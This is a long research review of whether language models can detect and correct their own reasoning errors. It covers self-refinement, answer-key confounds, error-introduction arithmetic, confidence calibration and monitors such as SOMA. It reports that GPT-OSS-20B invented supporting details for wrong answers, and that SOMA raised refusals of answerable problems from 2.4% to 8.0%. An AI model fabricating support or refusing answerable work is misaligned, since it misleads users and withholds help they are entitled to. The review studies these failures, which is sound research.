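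That evidence came from a few examples in one model that outsiders can't inspect. Maar and colleagues therefore tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To steer a model towards a rhyme, they took the average difference in hidden states between first lines with that rhyme and first lines with another, and added it at a single token at the end of a new first line. When one first line ended in "a bird's wing", the model's second line was "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering towards rhymes with "night", the model instead wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

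The researchers also tested whether the middle of the second line led up to the rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in the missing word. Every model supplied a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, although nothing in the prompt now called for a rhyme. Planning also appeared in answers to questions, where steering at the question mark changed whether the model wrote "a" or "an" before the noun.

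These results rule out pure momentum, in which a model picks each word only to follow from the words before it. They also show a different kind of commitment, in which a model that has settled on an ending may write towards it whether or not it is right. A line of verse is short, which fits Xu and colleagues' finding that such plans reach only a short way ahead. But when a question looks easy, even a short plan may include the answer.

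*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) may show a model building on an early mistake. Its puzzle asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash, and the right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 85–100% of its sampled responses, and letting it reason for up to 4,096 tokens made no real difference. A tool for reading hidden states indicated "walk" before the answer appeared, but it did so even in five of the six tested responses that ended in "drive". If the tool was right, the model could therefore reverse its early leaning. The tool's readings depended heavily on how the researchers worded their question to it, and they tested only one puzzle on one model.

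### How much trained reasoning removes

Trained reasoning removed self-conditioning on the running-total task. Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3 models in their reasoning mode, and accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier total was wrong. Asking other models for a chain of thought did not remove self-conditioning. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may direct a model towards getting the task right instead of continuing the pattern. The model may also work on each turn independently, because its reasoning from earlier turns is no longer in the prefix.

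The reasoning traces favour the second explanation, because the models didn't refer back to their earlier totals in them. They presumably worked out the sum again from the words, which avoids the old mistakes without detecting them. Models without trained reasoning also did better when the researchers removed older turns from the prefix.

Starting again is harder for a model when the reasoning it has to read contains the mistake. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models difficult problems, each with a wrong solution, usually from another model, and told them to check it before writing their own. The percentages below are for 21 problems from the 2025 HMMT, a mathematics competition.

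| Model | Correct with no draft | Correct after one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 48.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7% | 36.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% |

Telling the models that the draft was wrong didn't solve the problem. In a number puzzle, their new solutions still resembled the structure of the wrong draft more closely than solutions they wrote from scratch did. GPT-OSS-20B did badly even when it had correctly judged the draft wrong itself, whereas Nemotron models from Nvidia largely recovered in that situation.

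Qwen3 models were unaffected in one study and lost about 13 percentage points in the other, probably because the tasks differed. A model can recompute a running total from the list, but a wrong draft gives it a whole line of argument to follow. A long chain of thought is closer to the second case, because each abandoned attempt stays in the prefix while the model makes the next one.

Longer reasoning can even lead a model to build more support for a wrong guess. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), GPT-OSS-20B tentatively proposed answers to factual questions and then invented details to back them up, much as GPT-4 had in 2023. Its wrong final answers first appeared 45.7% of the way through short traces and 17.2% of the way through long ones. This doesn't prove that the model guessed sooner, because 17.2% of a long trace may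 be more tokens than 45.7% of a short one. But it did repeat the wrong answers more often when it reasoned for longer.

These experiments used different models and tasks, so they can't be combined to show how much each cause contributes to a model's commitment to its early mistakes. The habit of answering first accounted for most of the errors in the 2023 experiment, and it is the easiest cause to remove, since changing the prompt was enough. Imitation of the prefix is harder to remove. Trained reasoning eliminates it when the model can work from the original question. In the strongest models that Cheng and colleagues tested, a wrong draft lowered scores by at most about six percentage points on any of four mathematics competitions, but for GPT-OSS-20B, which also had trained reasoning, the drop was between 27 and 38 points.

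## Asking a model to review its finished answer

Cheng and colleagues found that a wrong draft in the prompt tends to make a model's next attempt worse. The most common way of getting a language model to correct itself is to show it its own finished answer and ask for a better one, which carries the same risk. Much of what made this method look very promising in 2023 was help that the models would not have in use, although newer models do gain from a review on some kinds of task.

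### Answer, critique, revise

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) gave the procedure its standard form. A model answers a question, is prompted for specific criticism of its answer, and is then prompted for an improved answer. The cycle runs up to four times, with the question and all earlier drafts and criticisms kept in the prompt. In one example, the model writes a loop that adds up the numbers from 1 to N, comments that the loop is slow, and replaces it with the formula N(N + 1)/2.

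Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average over seven tasks. The largest gains came on tasks where quality is a matter of preference, such as writing replies in a dialogue, where GPT-4's score rose from 25.4 to 74.6. On the GSM8K math word problems, GPT-4's score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%, and ChatGPT's from 74.8% to 75.0%. When ChatGPT reviewed its math answers, its feedback amounted to "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. Since about a quarter of its answers were wrong, it must have approved at least three quarters of its mistakes. When an outside source told the models which answers were wrong, the gain in math rose to more than five points, so their main difficulty seems to have been finding their mistakes.

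*Reflexion*, by Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), adds a memory of failed attempts. After each failure, the model writes a short account of what went wrong, and the next attempt starts with up to three of these accounts in the prompt. With this method, GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, rose from 80% to 91%. Accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, rose by 20 points.

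These models also had outside feedback. On HotpotQA, a program compared each answer with the correct one and reported whether it was right, and the model retried only the questions it had gotten wrong. The written accounts still added eight points over showing the model only its last attempt. On the programming problems, the model wrote its own tests, but a computer ran them.

### What the answer key contributed

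Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated such experiments with and without the answer key. When the key was used, the procedure stopped as soon as an answer was correct, so a review could never change a right answer to a wrong one. In intrinsic self-correction, the model had to decide whether to keep its answer without the key. CommonSenseQA, the second test in the table, contains multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

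| Model and test | First answer | Reviews with answer key | One review, no key | Two reviews, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

Most of GPT-3.5's gain on CommonSenseQA could have come from guessing. Each question has five options, and the model can eliminate one whenever the answer key marks its answer wrong. The model first missed 24.2% of the questions. If it had then picked at random among the remaining options, it would have got a quarter of those right on the first retry and a third of the rest on the second. That would have raised its accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, compared with the 89.7% it actually reached.

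Without the answer key, asking for a review sometimes introduced errors. One problem asked what Terry spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75. The next prompt told it to find problems with this answer, wording that invited a false alarm. The model reported a nonexistent mistake in its calculation and changed the answer to a wrong one.

More neutral wording helped but did not solve the problem. Huang and colleagues tried three review prompts on a later version of GPT-4, including a neutral one that allowed for the answer being correct or incorrect, and accuracy fell with all of them. Some of the drops were tiny. On the 200-question test, a drop from 91.5% to 91.0% is a single answer. The evidence of harm is much stronger for Llama-2, an open model from Meta, whose accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.0% to 36.5% after two reviews with the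 same neutral prompt.

Accuracy before and after a review doesn't show how many answers the model corrected and how many it made wrong. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calculates the possible numbers from published totals. GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after one review without the answer key. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so the model could have corrected anywhere from none to all nine, while making between 8 and 17 right answers wrong. With the key, it can't have made any right answers wrong, so the rise from 191 to 195 means it corrected four.

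### Fair comparisons

A review can also seem to work because the first answer was worse than it needed to be. One task in *Self-Refine* was to write a text using all of 20 to 30 given words. It wasn't clear from the first prompt that every word had to appear, but in the review the model was told to find the missing ones. ChatGPT's coverage rose from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, a later version of the model covered 81.8% of the words without a review and 75.1% after one.

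One round of answer, critique and revision takes three calls to the model. The same three calls could instead produce three independent answers and a majority vote, a method called *self-consistency*. On GSM8K, voting over three answers raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 76.7% to 82.5%. Huang and colleagues made the same comparison for *multi-agent debate*, in which copies of a model criticise one another's answers. With nine responses, debate reached 83.0% and voting reached 88.2%.

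The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied such standards to the whole literature. It separates studies of what a model can do alone from studies of whether outside information can improve the model's best first answer. The survey found no earlier work in which models successfully corrected themselves on general tasks through prompting alone. It found that self-correction did work when models had reliable outside feedback or large-scale training in self-correction. It also worked on a few unusually favourable tasks, such as those whose answers split into parts that a model can check separately.

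Weak first answers are still a problem in recent work. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 open models, and the small Llama-3.1-8B made one of the most striking gains, from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, a benchmark study by Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), the same model scored about 82% on a sample of GSM8K questions at the first attempt. Zhang's procedure evidently made the first answers less accurate, and the review recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

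CorrectBench, a benchmark from Tie and colleagues, raises a similar doubt. Its largest gains were on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where Self-Refine raised the average score of several models from 18.6% to 40.7%. GPQA questions normally have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. A starting score below that suggests a fault in the prompt or the scoring that the review happened to repair. On GSM8K, a review method called *chain-of-verification*, in which the model writes and answers questions to check its draft, raised the average from 86.5% to 92.2%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning in the first place gave almost the same score, 92.0%.

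### When a review pays

Whether a review raises accuracy depends on two rates. The *error-correction rate* (ECR) is the share of wrong answers that the review makes right, and the *error-introduction rate* (EIR) is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, use them to treat repeated review as a process with two states, correct and incorrect. If Acc is the accuracy before a review, the accuracy afterwards is

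Acc′ = Acc × (1 − EIR) + (1 − Acc) × ECR

The first term is the right answers that survive, and the second is the wrong answers that the model fixes. Subtracting Acc from both sides gives the change:

Acc′ − Acc = (1 − Acc) × ECR − Acc × EIR

This is positive when the model fixes more answers than it spoils. Dividing by EIR and by (1 − Acc), both assumed to be above zero, gives Liu and Meng's condition:

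ECR / EIR > Acc / (1 − Acc)

A review that fixes 20% of a model's wrong answers and spoils 6% of its right ones can lower or raise accuracy, depending on how accurate the model was before the review. If the model got 800 of 1,000 questions right, the review fixes 40 of the 200 wrong answers but spoils 48 of the 800 right ones, so accuracy falls from 80% to 79.2%. Because there are four right answers for every wrong one, the review raises accuracy only if the rate of fixing is more than four times the rate of spoiling, and here it is about 3.3 times. If the model got 700 right, the review fixes 60 answers and spoils 42, so accuracy rises from 70% to 71.8%.

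This is Miranda's two-state process, except that each step is a whole review instead of a token. So if the rates stay the same, repeated reviews move accuracy toward ECR / (ECR + EIR), which is 76.9% in this example. Accuracy rises if it starts below that level and falls if it starts above it.

The condition is much harder to meet when a model is already accurate. Reitich, who derives the same formula, notes that the rate of fixing wrong answers must be more than 3 times the rate of spoiling right ones at 75% accuracy, and more than 19 times at 95%. At 95%, a model that spoils more than one in 19 of its right answers would lose accuracy even if it fixed every wrong one. In CorrectBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used chain-of-verification on three difficult sets of questions and fixed 40.8% of its wrong answers but spoiled 7.5% of its right ones. At those rates, review would lower accuracy on any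 test where the model already scored above about 84%.

Better models may also make errors that are harder to fix. Li found that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors on the harder GSM8K problems were calculation errors, compared with 22% for a stronger DeepSeek model, which more often set up the problem incorrectly. After three rounds of review, GPT-3.5 had fixed 68% of its wrong answers, while DeepSeek fixed 20% in the first round and no more after that. Li had the models review only wrong answers, so these figures don't show how often review would make a right answer wrong.

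### Which models pass

Liu and Meng tested OpenAI and Anthropic models, among others, on GSM8K, harder mathematics problems, and yes/no questions that need several steps. Repeated review raised the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini by 3.4 percentage points and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.6. The accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini did not change. The other models, including GPT-5, lost accuracy. The models that avoided a loss all had error-introduction rates below about 0.5%, while those that lost accuracy had higher rates.

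Since that is a correlation among a few models, Liu and Meng also changed the error-introduction rate directly, by prompting GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer before revising. The rate fell from 2% to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. A 2% rate can lower the score by at most two points per review, so the original loss must have built up over several rounds. But a gain of only 0.2 points means that the model still fixed almost nothing. Liu and Meng suspect that raising the correction rate requires training.

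A model can get through review without making its answers worse even if it doesn't check them. In Zhang's study, OLMo-3-7B answered 533 of 1,319 GSM8K questions correctly both before and after review, and no answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The model was asked to reply KEEP or CHANGE. It replied KEEP 869 times, and another 432 replies were unclear and counted as KEEP by default. A zero rate of introduced errors therefore has to be read together with the correction rate, which was also zero here.

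Across the open models Zhang tested, a review lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, compared with 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. Average accuracy fell with all five instructions used to review the same BoolQ answers, but wording again mattered, and the drop was smallest with the neutral instruction. Stronger encouragement to switch answers led to more corrections, but the number of correct answers changed to wrong ones rose by more.

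Further rounds of review don't necessarily repair the damage of the first. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) had models judge their own answers and revise those they judged wrong. The models failed to recognise many correct answers, so over several rounds they changed them to wrong ones. Even when the study took nine judgments each time and allowed a revision only if a majority, or all nine, were "wrong", the models largely introduced more errors than they fixed.

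### When checking is easier than solving

Huang and colleagues argue that reviews should generally help little. If a model is well trained and has a good prompt, its first answer should already be about the best it can give, and a request to reconsider adds no information about the problem. One reply is that checking can be much easier than solving. Filling in a hard sudoku takes a long time, but confirming that a completed grid obeys the rules takes little, so a review might catch what the first attempt missed.

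Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 review its own answers to problems that a simple program can check. The problems were combining four numbers to make 24, colouring a network so that no linked points share a colour, and planning tasks such as rearranging stacks of blocks. GPT-4's performance fell sharply when it criticised its own answers, but improved substantially when a correct program checked them instead. Most of this improvement remained when GPT-4 received no criticism and simply tried again until the program accepted an answer, so the written critique, the part that looks most like reflection, added little.

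Newer models do much better on at least one task of this type. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested models without outside help on *Boolean satisfiability*, in which a model must set variables to true or false to make a long logical formula true. Finding such a setting can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the formula clause by clause.

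| Model | First answer | After one review | Right answers spoiled (share of all questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 0.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 0% |

The same models spoiled more answers on tasks where answers are harder to check. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of all answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, a net gain of 1.3 points. Stav and colleagues also had other models rate how easy it is to check answers to about 23 types of reasoning problem, and the easier types tended to gain more from review. In Codenames, a word game where several clues may be equally good, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue on about 99% of turns,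 and its score fell.

These results are good evidence that intrinsic self-correction can work, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from checking, because Stav and colleagues didn't compare a review with a fresh attempt of the same length or a vote over several attempts. The low rate of right answers changed to wrong ones on the logic task suggests real checking, since a model that often failed the first time would probably lose some of its right answers if it simply started again.

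The effect of a review also depends on the form of the answer. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) compares free writing with multiple choice. In free writing, a review produces a new text that can drift away from a good draft, and larger models were better at preventing this. In multiple choice, the model only has to weigh the same options again, which suited smaller models. But a review can make multiple-choice answers worse too. GPT-3.5 lost half its accuracy on CommonSenseQA, and Huang and colleagues think this happened because the wrong options there often look relevant, so a model told to reconsider easily finds a plausible alternative.

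### Repeating the same mistake

When a task has many acceptable answers, researchers can see whether a model's revision fixes the fault the model just described. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write four questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to measure whether people think past a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The models' questions also had to have a tempting wrong answer, and could not be copied from the existing test.

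Three language models acted as judges and flagged the failures. Each tested model then explained its failures, wrote advice for itself, and tried again with this advice in the prompt. The average share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. As with Huang's answer key, this figure could not fall, because the tested models retried only questions that had failed.

When a retry failed, it repeated the original kind of failure 85% of the time. Because a few kinds of failure were very common, Weatherhead and colleagues estimate that chance alone would have produced 75%. The excess of about 11 points is modest, but a model that had understood its mistake should repeat it less often than chance. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, proposed a well-known puzzle about lily pads that double every day, reasoning wrongly that it was not part of the test. On the second attempt, it proposed the same puzzle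 with the same justification.

Simply trying again worked about as well as two of the three kinds of self-written advice. Only a full explanation of the failure did better on average, and for six of the eight models its advantage was not statistically reliable. This matches the GPT-4 planning results, where most of the benefit also came from another attempt after an outside judge had rejected the last one. But the judgments agreed only moderately with those of two human raters, who checked a fifth of the cases.

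### Reviewing an answer and monitoring one's reasoning

Weatherhead and colleagues compare their models with people, who often catch a mistake while they are still making it. But in their experiment, as in the others here, the researcher decides when the model reconsiders, so the results don't show whether it would interrupt itself. The request alone may also suggest that something is wrong. A model that does badly under these conditions might still be good at noticing a mistake in the middle of a calculation without being asked, when the numbers it needs are only a few words back.

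The difference matters most for reasoning models, which may have reviewed their work several times before answering. Tie and colleagues found that extra review methods did little for DeepSeek-V3, which learned some of its checking habits from R1, and they suggest that its built-in correction had left little to fix. Stav and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the small gains of Gemini's Pro models. Both explanations are plausible, but neither study measured the corrections the models made before giving their first answers.

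In the pencil problem, one reasoning model might write 96, catch the mistake and answer 43. Another might miss the mistake, answer 48, and approve that answer when asked to review it. Reviewing changes neither answer, so both models have a gain of zero, although only the first monitored its reasoning.

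## Finding an error compared with fixing it

A model that still answers 48 after a review may have missed the error at 96, or it may have noticed a problem and failed to fix it. Researchers can separate these failures by either finding or fixing the error for the model and measuring how well it does the other task. The best-known early study of this kind concluded that language models can fix their errors but can't find them. Later experiments only partly support this conclusion, because models often fail to fix an error even when someone points it out.

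### Locating the first wrong step

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues collected 2,186 chains of thought that Google's PaLM 2 produced while solving five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically. Most of the chains contained a mistake. In one, the model was sorting four words and left out "hypochlorite" at the fourth step. People without special training agreed almost perfectly on where the first mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of five language models tested, correctly located the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 52.9% of the chains.

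The models more often reported mistakes in chains that had none when they judged every step separately, especially when they reasoned about each step. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each extra judgment gives a model another chance to report a mistake.

To test correction, they deleted the first wrong step from PaLM 2's chains, had the model write a different one, and let it continue to a new answer. Depending on the puzzle, this fixed 18–44% of the wrong answers, compared with 5–22% when they restarted the chain from a random step. Knowing the location helped, but most wrong answers stayed wrong on every puzzle. The task was also easier than ordinary self-correction, because the procedure removed the mistake from the prefix and retried when the new step was identical to the old one. As *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* points out, continuing from a correct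 prefix takes only the abilities needed to solve the problem in the first place.

Reasoning models are much better at finding these mistakes. When von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) gave them the same chains in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, OpenAI's o3 located 64–92% of the mistakes, depending on the puzzle. GPT-4 had located 17–62% when it read each whole chain at once.

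Models still have trouble finding errors in harder problems. On the advanced competition problems of *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5 was good at finding the first error, but the other models did worse. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested later models on the same problems, and Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 62.5% of the wrong steps.

In all these tests, a model is asked to look for a mistake in a finished chain, usually one that another model wrote. This is a different task from noticing its own mistake while writing.

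### Confidence at the moment of the mistake

Theron measured this with four open models of 7 to 15 billion parameters, none of them a reasoning model. The models worked through math problems and, after every step, gave one percentage for their confidence in that step and another for their confidence that everything so far was correct. From 15,200 attempts, Theron kept those on problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, so that a failure didn't simply mean the problem was too hard for it. Claude Opus 5.5 then marked the first wrong step in each chain, which gave 2,017 chains with an error. In a blind check of 30 chains, Theron agreed with 28 of Claude's labels.

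At the first wrong step, the models' average confidence that they were still on track ranged from 95.1% to 99.9%. Confidence dropped by ten points or more at 8.7% of Llama's errors and at no more than 1.6% of the other models' errors. Some of Llama's drops were probably due to chance, since 4.1% of comparable correct steps had a drop that large too.

Consistently high confidence could still be informative if it were slightly lower after mistakes. Theron checked for this with a measure called *AUROC*. It is the probability that the model was less confident at a random step from the first error onwards than at a random step before it, with a tie counting as half. A perfect monitor scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

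Later steps are more likely to follow an error, so a monitor that used only the step number would have scored 0.69 to 0.74. Theron therefore compared only steps at the same position in a chain, and the models' confidence then scored between 0.500 and 0.561. Microsoft's Phi-4, the largest of the four models and the best at math, scored 0.500.

The models' confidence in the latest step was also inconsistent with their confidence in the whole chain. A model that gives each step a 95% chance of being right, assuming the earlier steps are right, should give a six-step chain only a 0.95⁶, or about 74%, chance. But the two percentages hardly differed. Theron takes this to mean that the models were repeating one number instead of combining the risk of error from each step.

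Theron suggests three possible reasons for the failure. The models may tend to stick to what they have just written, they may be unable to judge such steps at all, or their internal states may reflect uncertainty that the percentages don't. Showing the models their own steps in a fresh prompt would help separate the first two reasons, but Theron didn't try this. In the snowballing experiment, GPT-4 rejected most of its own false claims in a new conversation, which suggests that the first reason plays some part. Probes of hidden states are relevant to the third.

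Stated confidence does seem to be a poor measure of doubt. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) measured the confidence of two small image-reasoning models just before they expressed hesitation and again one sentence later. Neither model's confidence fell systematically, and in Qwen3-VL the two values were within 0.02 of each other 78.5% of the time. In one example, Qwen3-VL hesitated six times, gave its confidence as 9 out of 10, and answered wrongly. Either the hesitation was only a habit of style, or the model had real doubts that its confidence score didn't reflect. If the doubts were real, Theron's percentages would understate what the models detect.

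Larger models can give more useful confidence estimates for whole answers. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated its confidence before and after solving logic problems. Its confidence predicted whether its answers were correct less well after it had written out a solution (AUROC 0.695) than before (0.767).

### What happens when someone else supplies the doubt

Theron then tested whether the models could use doubt they had not generated themselves. Theron took a sample of the chains with an error, cut each one just after the first wrong step, replaced both percentages with a chosen value, and had the model continue. For comparison, Theron also cut correct chains at similar depths. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the correct answer.

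| Model | Wrong step, 95% tag | Wrong step, 10% tag | Right step, 95% tag | Right step, 10% tag | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% | 56% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% | 67% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% | 45% |

After a wrong step, the 10% tag raised the success rate by 3.7 to 22.5 points compared with the 95% tag, even though it contained no information about what was wrong. Phi-4's large gain is the least certain because it is based on only 25 chains, compared with 80 for each of the other models.

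Theron also tried a version of the prompt that told the models to re-examine their work whenever their confidence in the chain fell below 50%. The 10% tag then raised success after wrong steps to 38.5% for Phi-4 and 32.5% for Llama, but it cut Llama's success after right steps from 76.2% to 53.4%. With this prompt and tag, Llama backtracked in 92.3% of continuations from wrong steps and 91.7% from right steps. Phi-4 did so in 83.5% of both. The tag therefore made these models reconsider, but it did little to help them distinguish wrong steps from right ones.

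A separate monitor that inserted the tag would have to be right often enough to make up for this damage. Its *precision*, π, is the share of the steps it flags that are really wrong. Call the gain after a wrong step Δerr and the loss after a right step Δclean. The average change in success per flag is then

π × Δerr − (1 − π) × Δclean

Setting this to zero and solving for π gives the break-even precision:

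π* = Δclean / (Δerr + Δclean)

For Llama with the ordinary prompt, flagging a wrong step gains 20.8 − 10.6 = 10.2 points and flagging a right step loses 81.8 − 68.8 = 13.0 points, so the break-even precision π* is 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0), or 56%. If the monitor flagged 100 steps and 56 of them were wrong, it would gain about 5.7 correct answers from those and lose about 5.7 from the other 44. With the instruction to re-examine, the break-even precision ranged from 20.5% for Phi-4 to 81.4% for Mistral, although Phi-4's loss after right steps was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

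A monitor's precision also depends on how common errors are. About four in ten steps in the *Hard2Verify* solutions were wrong, and 82% of the steps that Claude Opus 4.6 flagged were real errors. That precision would be enough for every model in the table. But the model's scores imply that it also flagged about 10% of the correct steps. If only one step in 20 were wrong and it otherwise performed the same, about 24% of its flags would be correct, which is too few for any model in the table.

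False alarms also build up over a chain. In Theron's example, a monitor wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, and the model makes its first mistake at step six. By that point, there is a 23% chance that the monitor has interrupted correct reasoning at least once.

### Where an error starts and where it shows

A monitor can correctly detect an error but misidentify the step that caused it. Suppose the slip in the pencil problem had been 144 − 58 = 87. The next step would give each classroom 43.5 pencils, which is absurd, although the division is correct. The error becomes apparent in the third step but was made in the second, so redoing the division would produce 43.5 again.

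Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* that the usual way of checking a chain often flags a later consequence of a mistake instead of the mistake itself. A checker that works forwards tests whether each step follows from the text before it, so it may accept a plausible mistake. Their method, PRO, also tests whether each step is a sound basis for the next one. If a step passes the first test but fails the second, PRO breaks that part of the chain into smaller pieces and checks again. If the problem remains, it selects up to five steps that might be the source, rewrites each, and checks whether the inconsistency disappears.

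The benefit of looking ahead grew with the length of the reasoning. On the smallest number puzzles, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, PRO scored 98.4% and a forward-only checker scored 99.4%. On the largest, PRO scored 56.5% and the forward-only checker scored 46.6%, so both declined steeply. On medical reasoning, with all four models tested, PRO located more errors than the forward-only checker but also wrongly flagged more correct chains.

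Knowing the answer can draw a monitor's attention to a later consequence of an error instead of the error itself. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), monitors that received the answer missed 16.5% of faulty chains, compared with 38.3% for those that did not. But they flagged a step after the true first error in 34.7% of cases, up from 20.9%. This could happen if they worked backwards from the conclusion and stopped at the first problem they found. A test that measured only whether they noticed faulty chains would show only the improvement.

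The location of the error matters because a model that restarts after it keeps the mistake in its prefix. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* measured this effect with a method named Thought-ICS. The model writes one complete step at a time and ends each with a marker. If the answer is wrong, the model names the first faulty step, and the system deletes that step and everything after it before having the model continue. In the main experiment, eight models were told which of their answers were wrong, based on an answer key, so they only had to find and fix the errors.

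After the deletion, 60–80% of the remaining prefixes were free of errors, compared with 30–45% when the models had written an ordinary chain of thought and had to quote the faulty passage. The models were two to four times as likely to reach the right answer from an error-free prefix as from one that still contained the mistake. Overall, Thought-ICS raised accuracy by 20–40% over ordinary chain of thought, though part of this gain came from better first attempts when the models wrote one step at a time.

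The evidence about locating errors has two weaknesses. No humans labeled the first error, so three stronger models did, and they agreed on the exact step only 51% of the time. A model that pointed too early also received credit for an error-free prefix. But the larger models mostly pointed at or near the step that the three labeling models chose, so they weren't succeeding just by starting over.

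When the models had to decide for themselves which answers were wrong, false alarms again spoiled more answers than the corrections fixed. Some chains ended with the model judging its answer wrong but failing to find a faulty step. In this group, the process had spoiled 51.3% of the answers that were right at the start. Restoring the original answer in these cases, and whenever the model ran out of attempts, turned the overall loss into a gain. A model's failure to find a specific mistake can therefore be evidence that its alarm was false.

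### Giving the watching to another model

If a model monitors itself poorly while it writes, another model can monitor it. Qian and colleagues built SOMA, which pairs a reasoning model with a fast model called Jev. Given a passage and a statement about it, Jev returns only the probability that the statement is true. SOMA pauses the reasoning model about every 256 tokens and has Jev read what the reasoning model has written.

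SOMA is designed to look for behaviour that is visible in the text rather than for wrong steps. The correctness of an answer isn't visible in this way. One of its two statements describes a model that has reached a final answer and keeps checking it without naming any remaining concern. The other describes a model that has noticed missing or contradictory information in a problem but still tries to give a definite answer.

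To avoid reacting to a single doubtful reading, SOMA keeps a running score S. After each pause, it updates the score with Jev's probability p:

S ← max(0, S + log(p / (1 − p)))

A probability of 0.5 leaves the score S unchanged, 0.9 adds about 2.2, and 0.1 subtracts the same amount. When S first rises above zero, SOMA inserts a reminder into the reasoning and resets S. If S then reaches a threshold, SOMA ends the reasoning and steers the model to a final answer or a refusal. For Qwen3-8B on problems with missing information, the threshold was 4, so two readings of 0.9 after the reminder would be enough to reach it.

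On ordinary problems, SOMA reduced token use by 36% for Qwen3-8B and 16% for a smaller version of R1, and average accuracy rose slightly for both. In one case, it cut a chain from 21,665 tokens to 1,120 and kept the answer the model had already confirmed. On unanswerable problems, Qwen3-8B declined to answer 87.2% of the time, up from 70.5%, but it also refused 8.0% of answerable problems, up from 2.4%.

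The reminders alone hardly changed how often either model declined to answer. Qwen3-8B went from 72% to 74% on a smaller set of problems, and the R1 model fell from 36% to 32%. Almost all of the improvement came from SOMA's forced endings. The models in these cases had already written that information was missing, so they needed something to stop them from continuing. Detection is therefore not always the bottleneck in self-monitoring, although SOMA provides little evidence about how well models find a wrong calculation.

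### Whether detection is the bottleneck

Theron and Tyen et al. both conclude that a model's ability to detect errors limits self-correction more than its ability to repair them. The share of errors that a model deliberately corrects equals the share it detects multiplied by the share of those it can repair.

Llama's confidence fell noticeably at 8.7% of its errors. When Theron inserted a sentence to inform Llama that the last step contained an error, Llama reached the right answer 35.2% of the time. At these rates, Llama would correct about 3% of its errors by itself. Improving detection would help more than improving repair, because detecting every error would raise that share to 35.2%, while fixing every error it already detects would raise it only to 8.7%.

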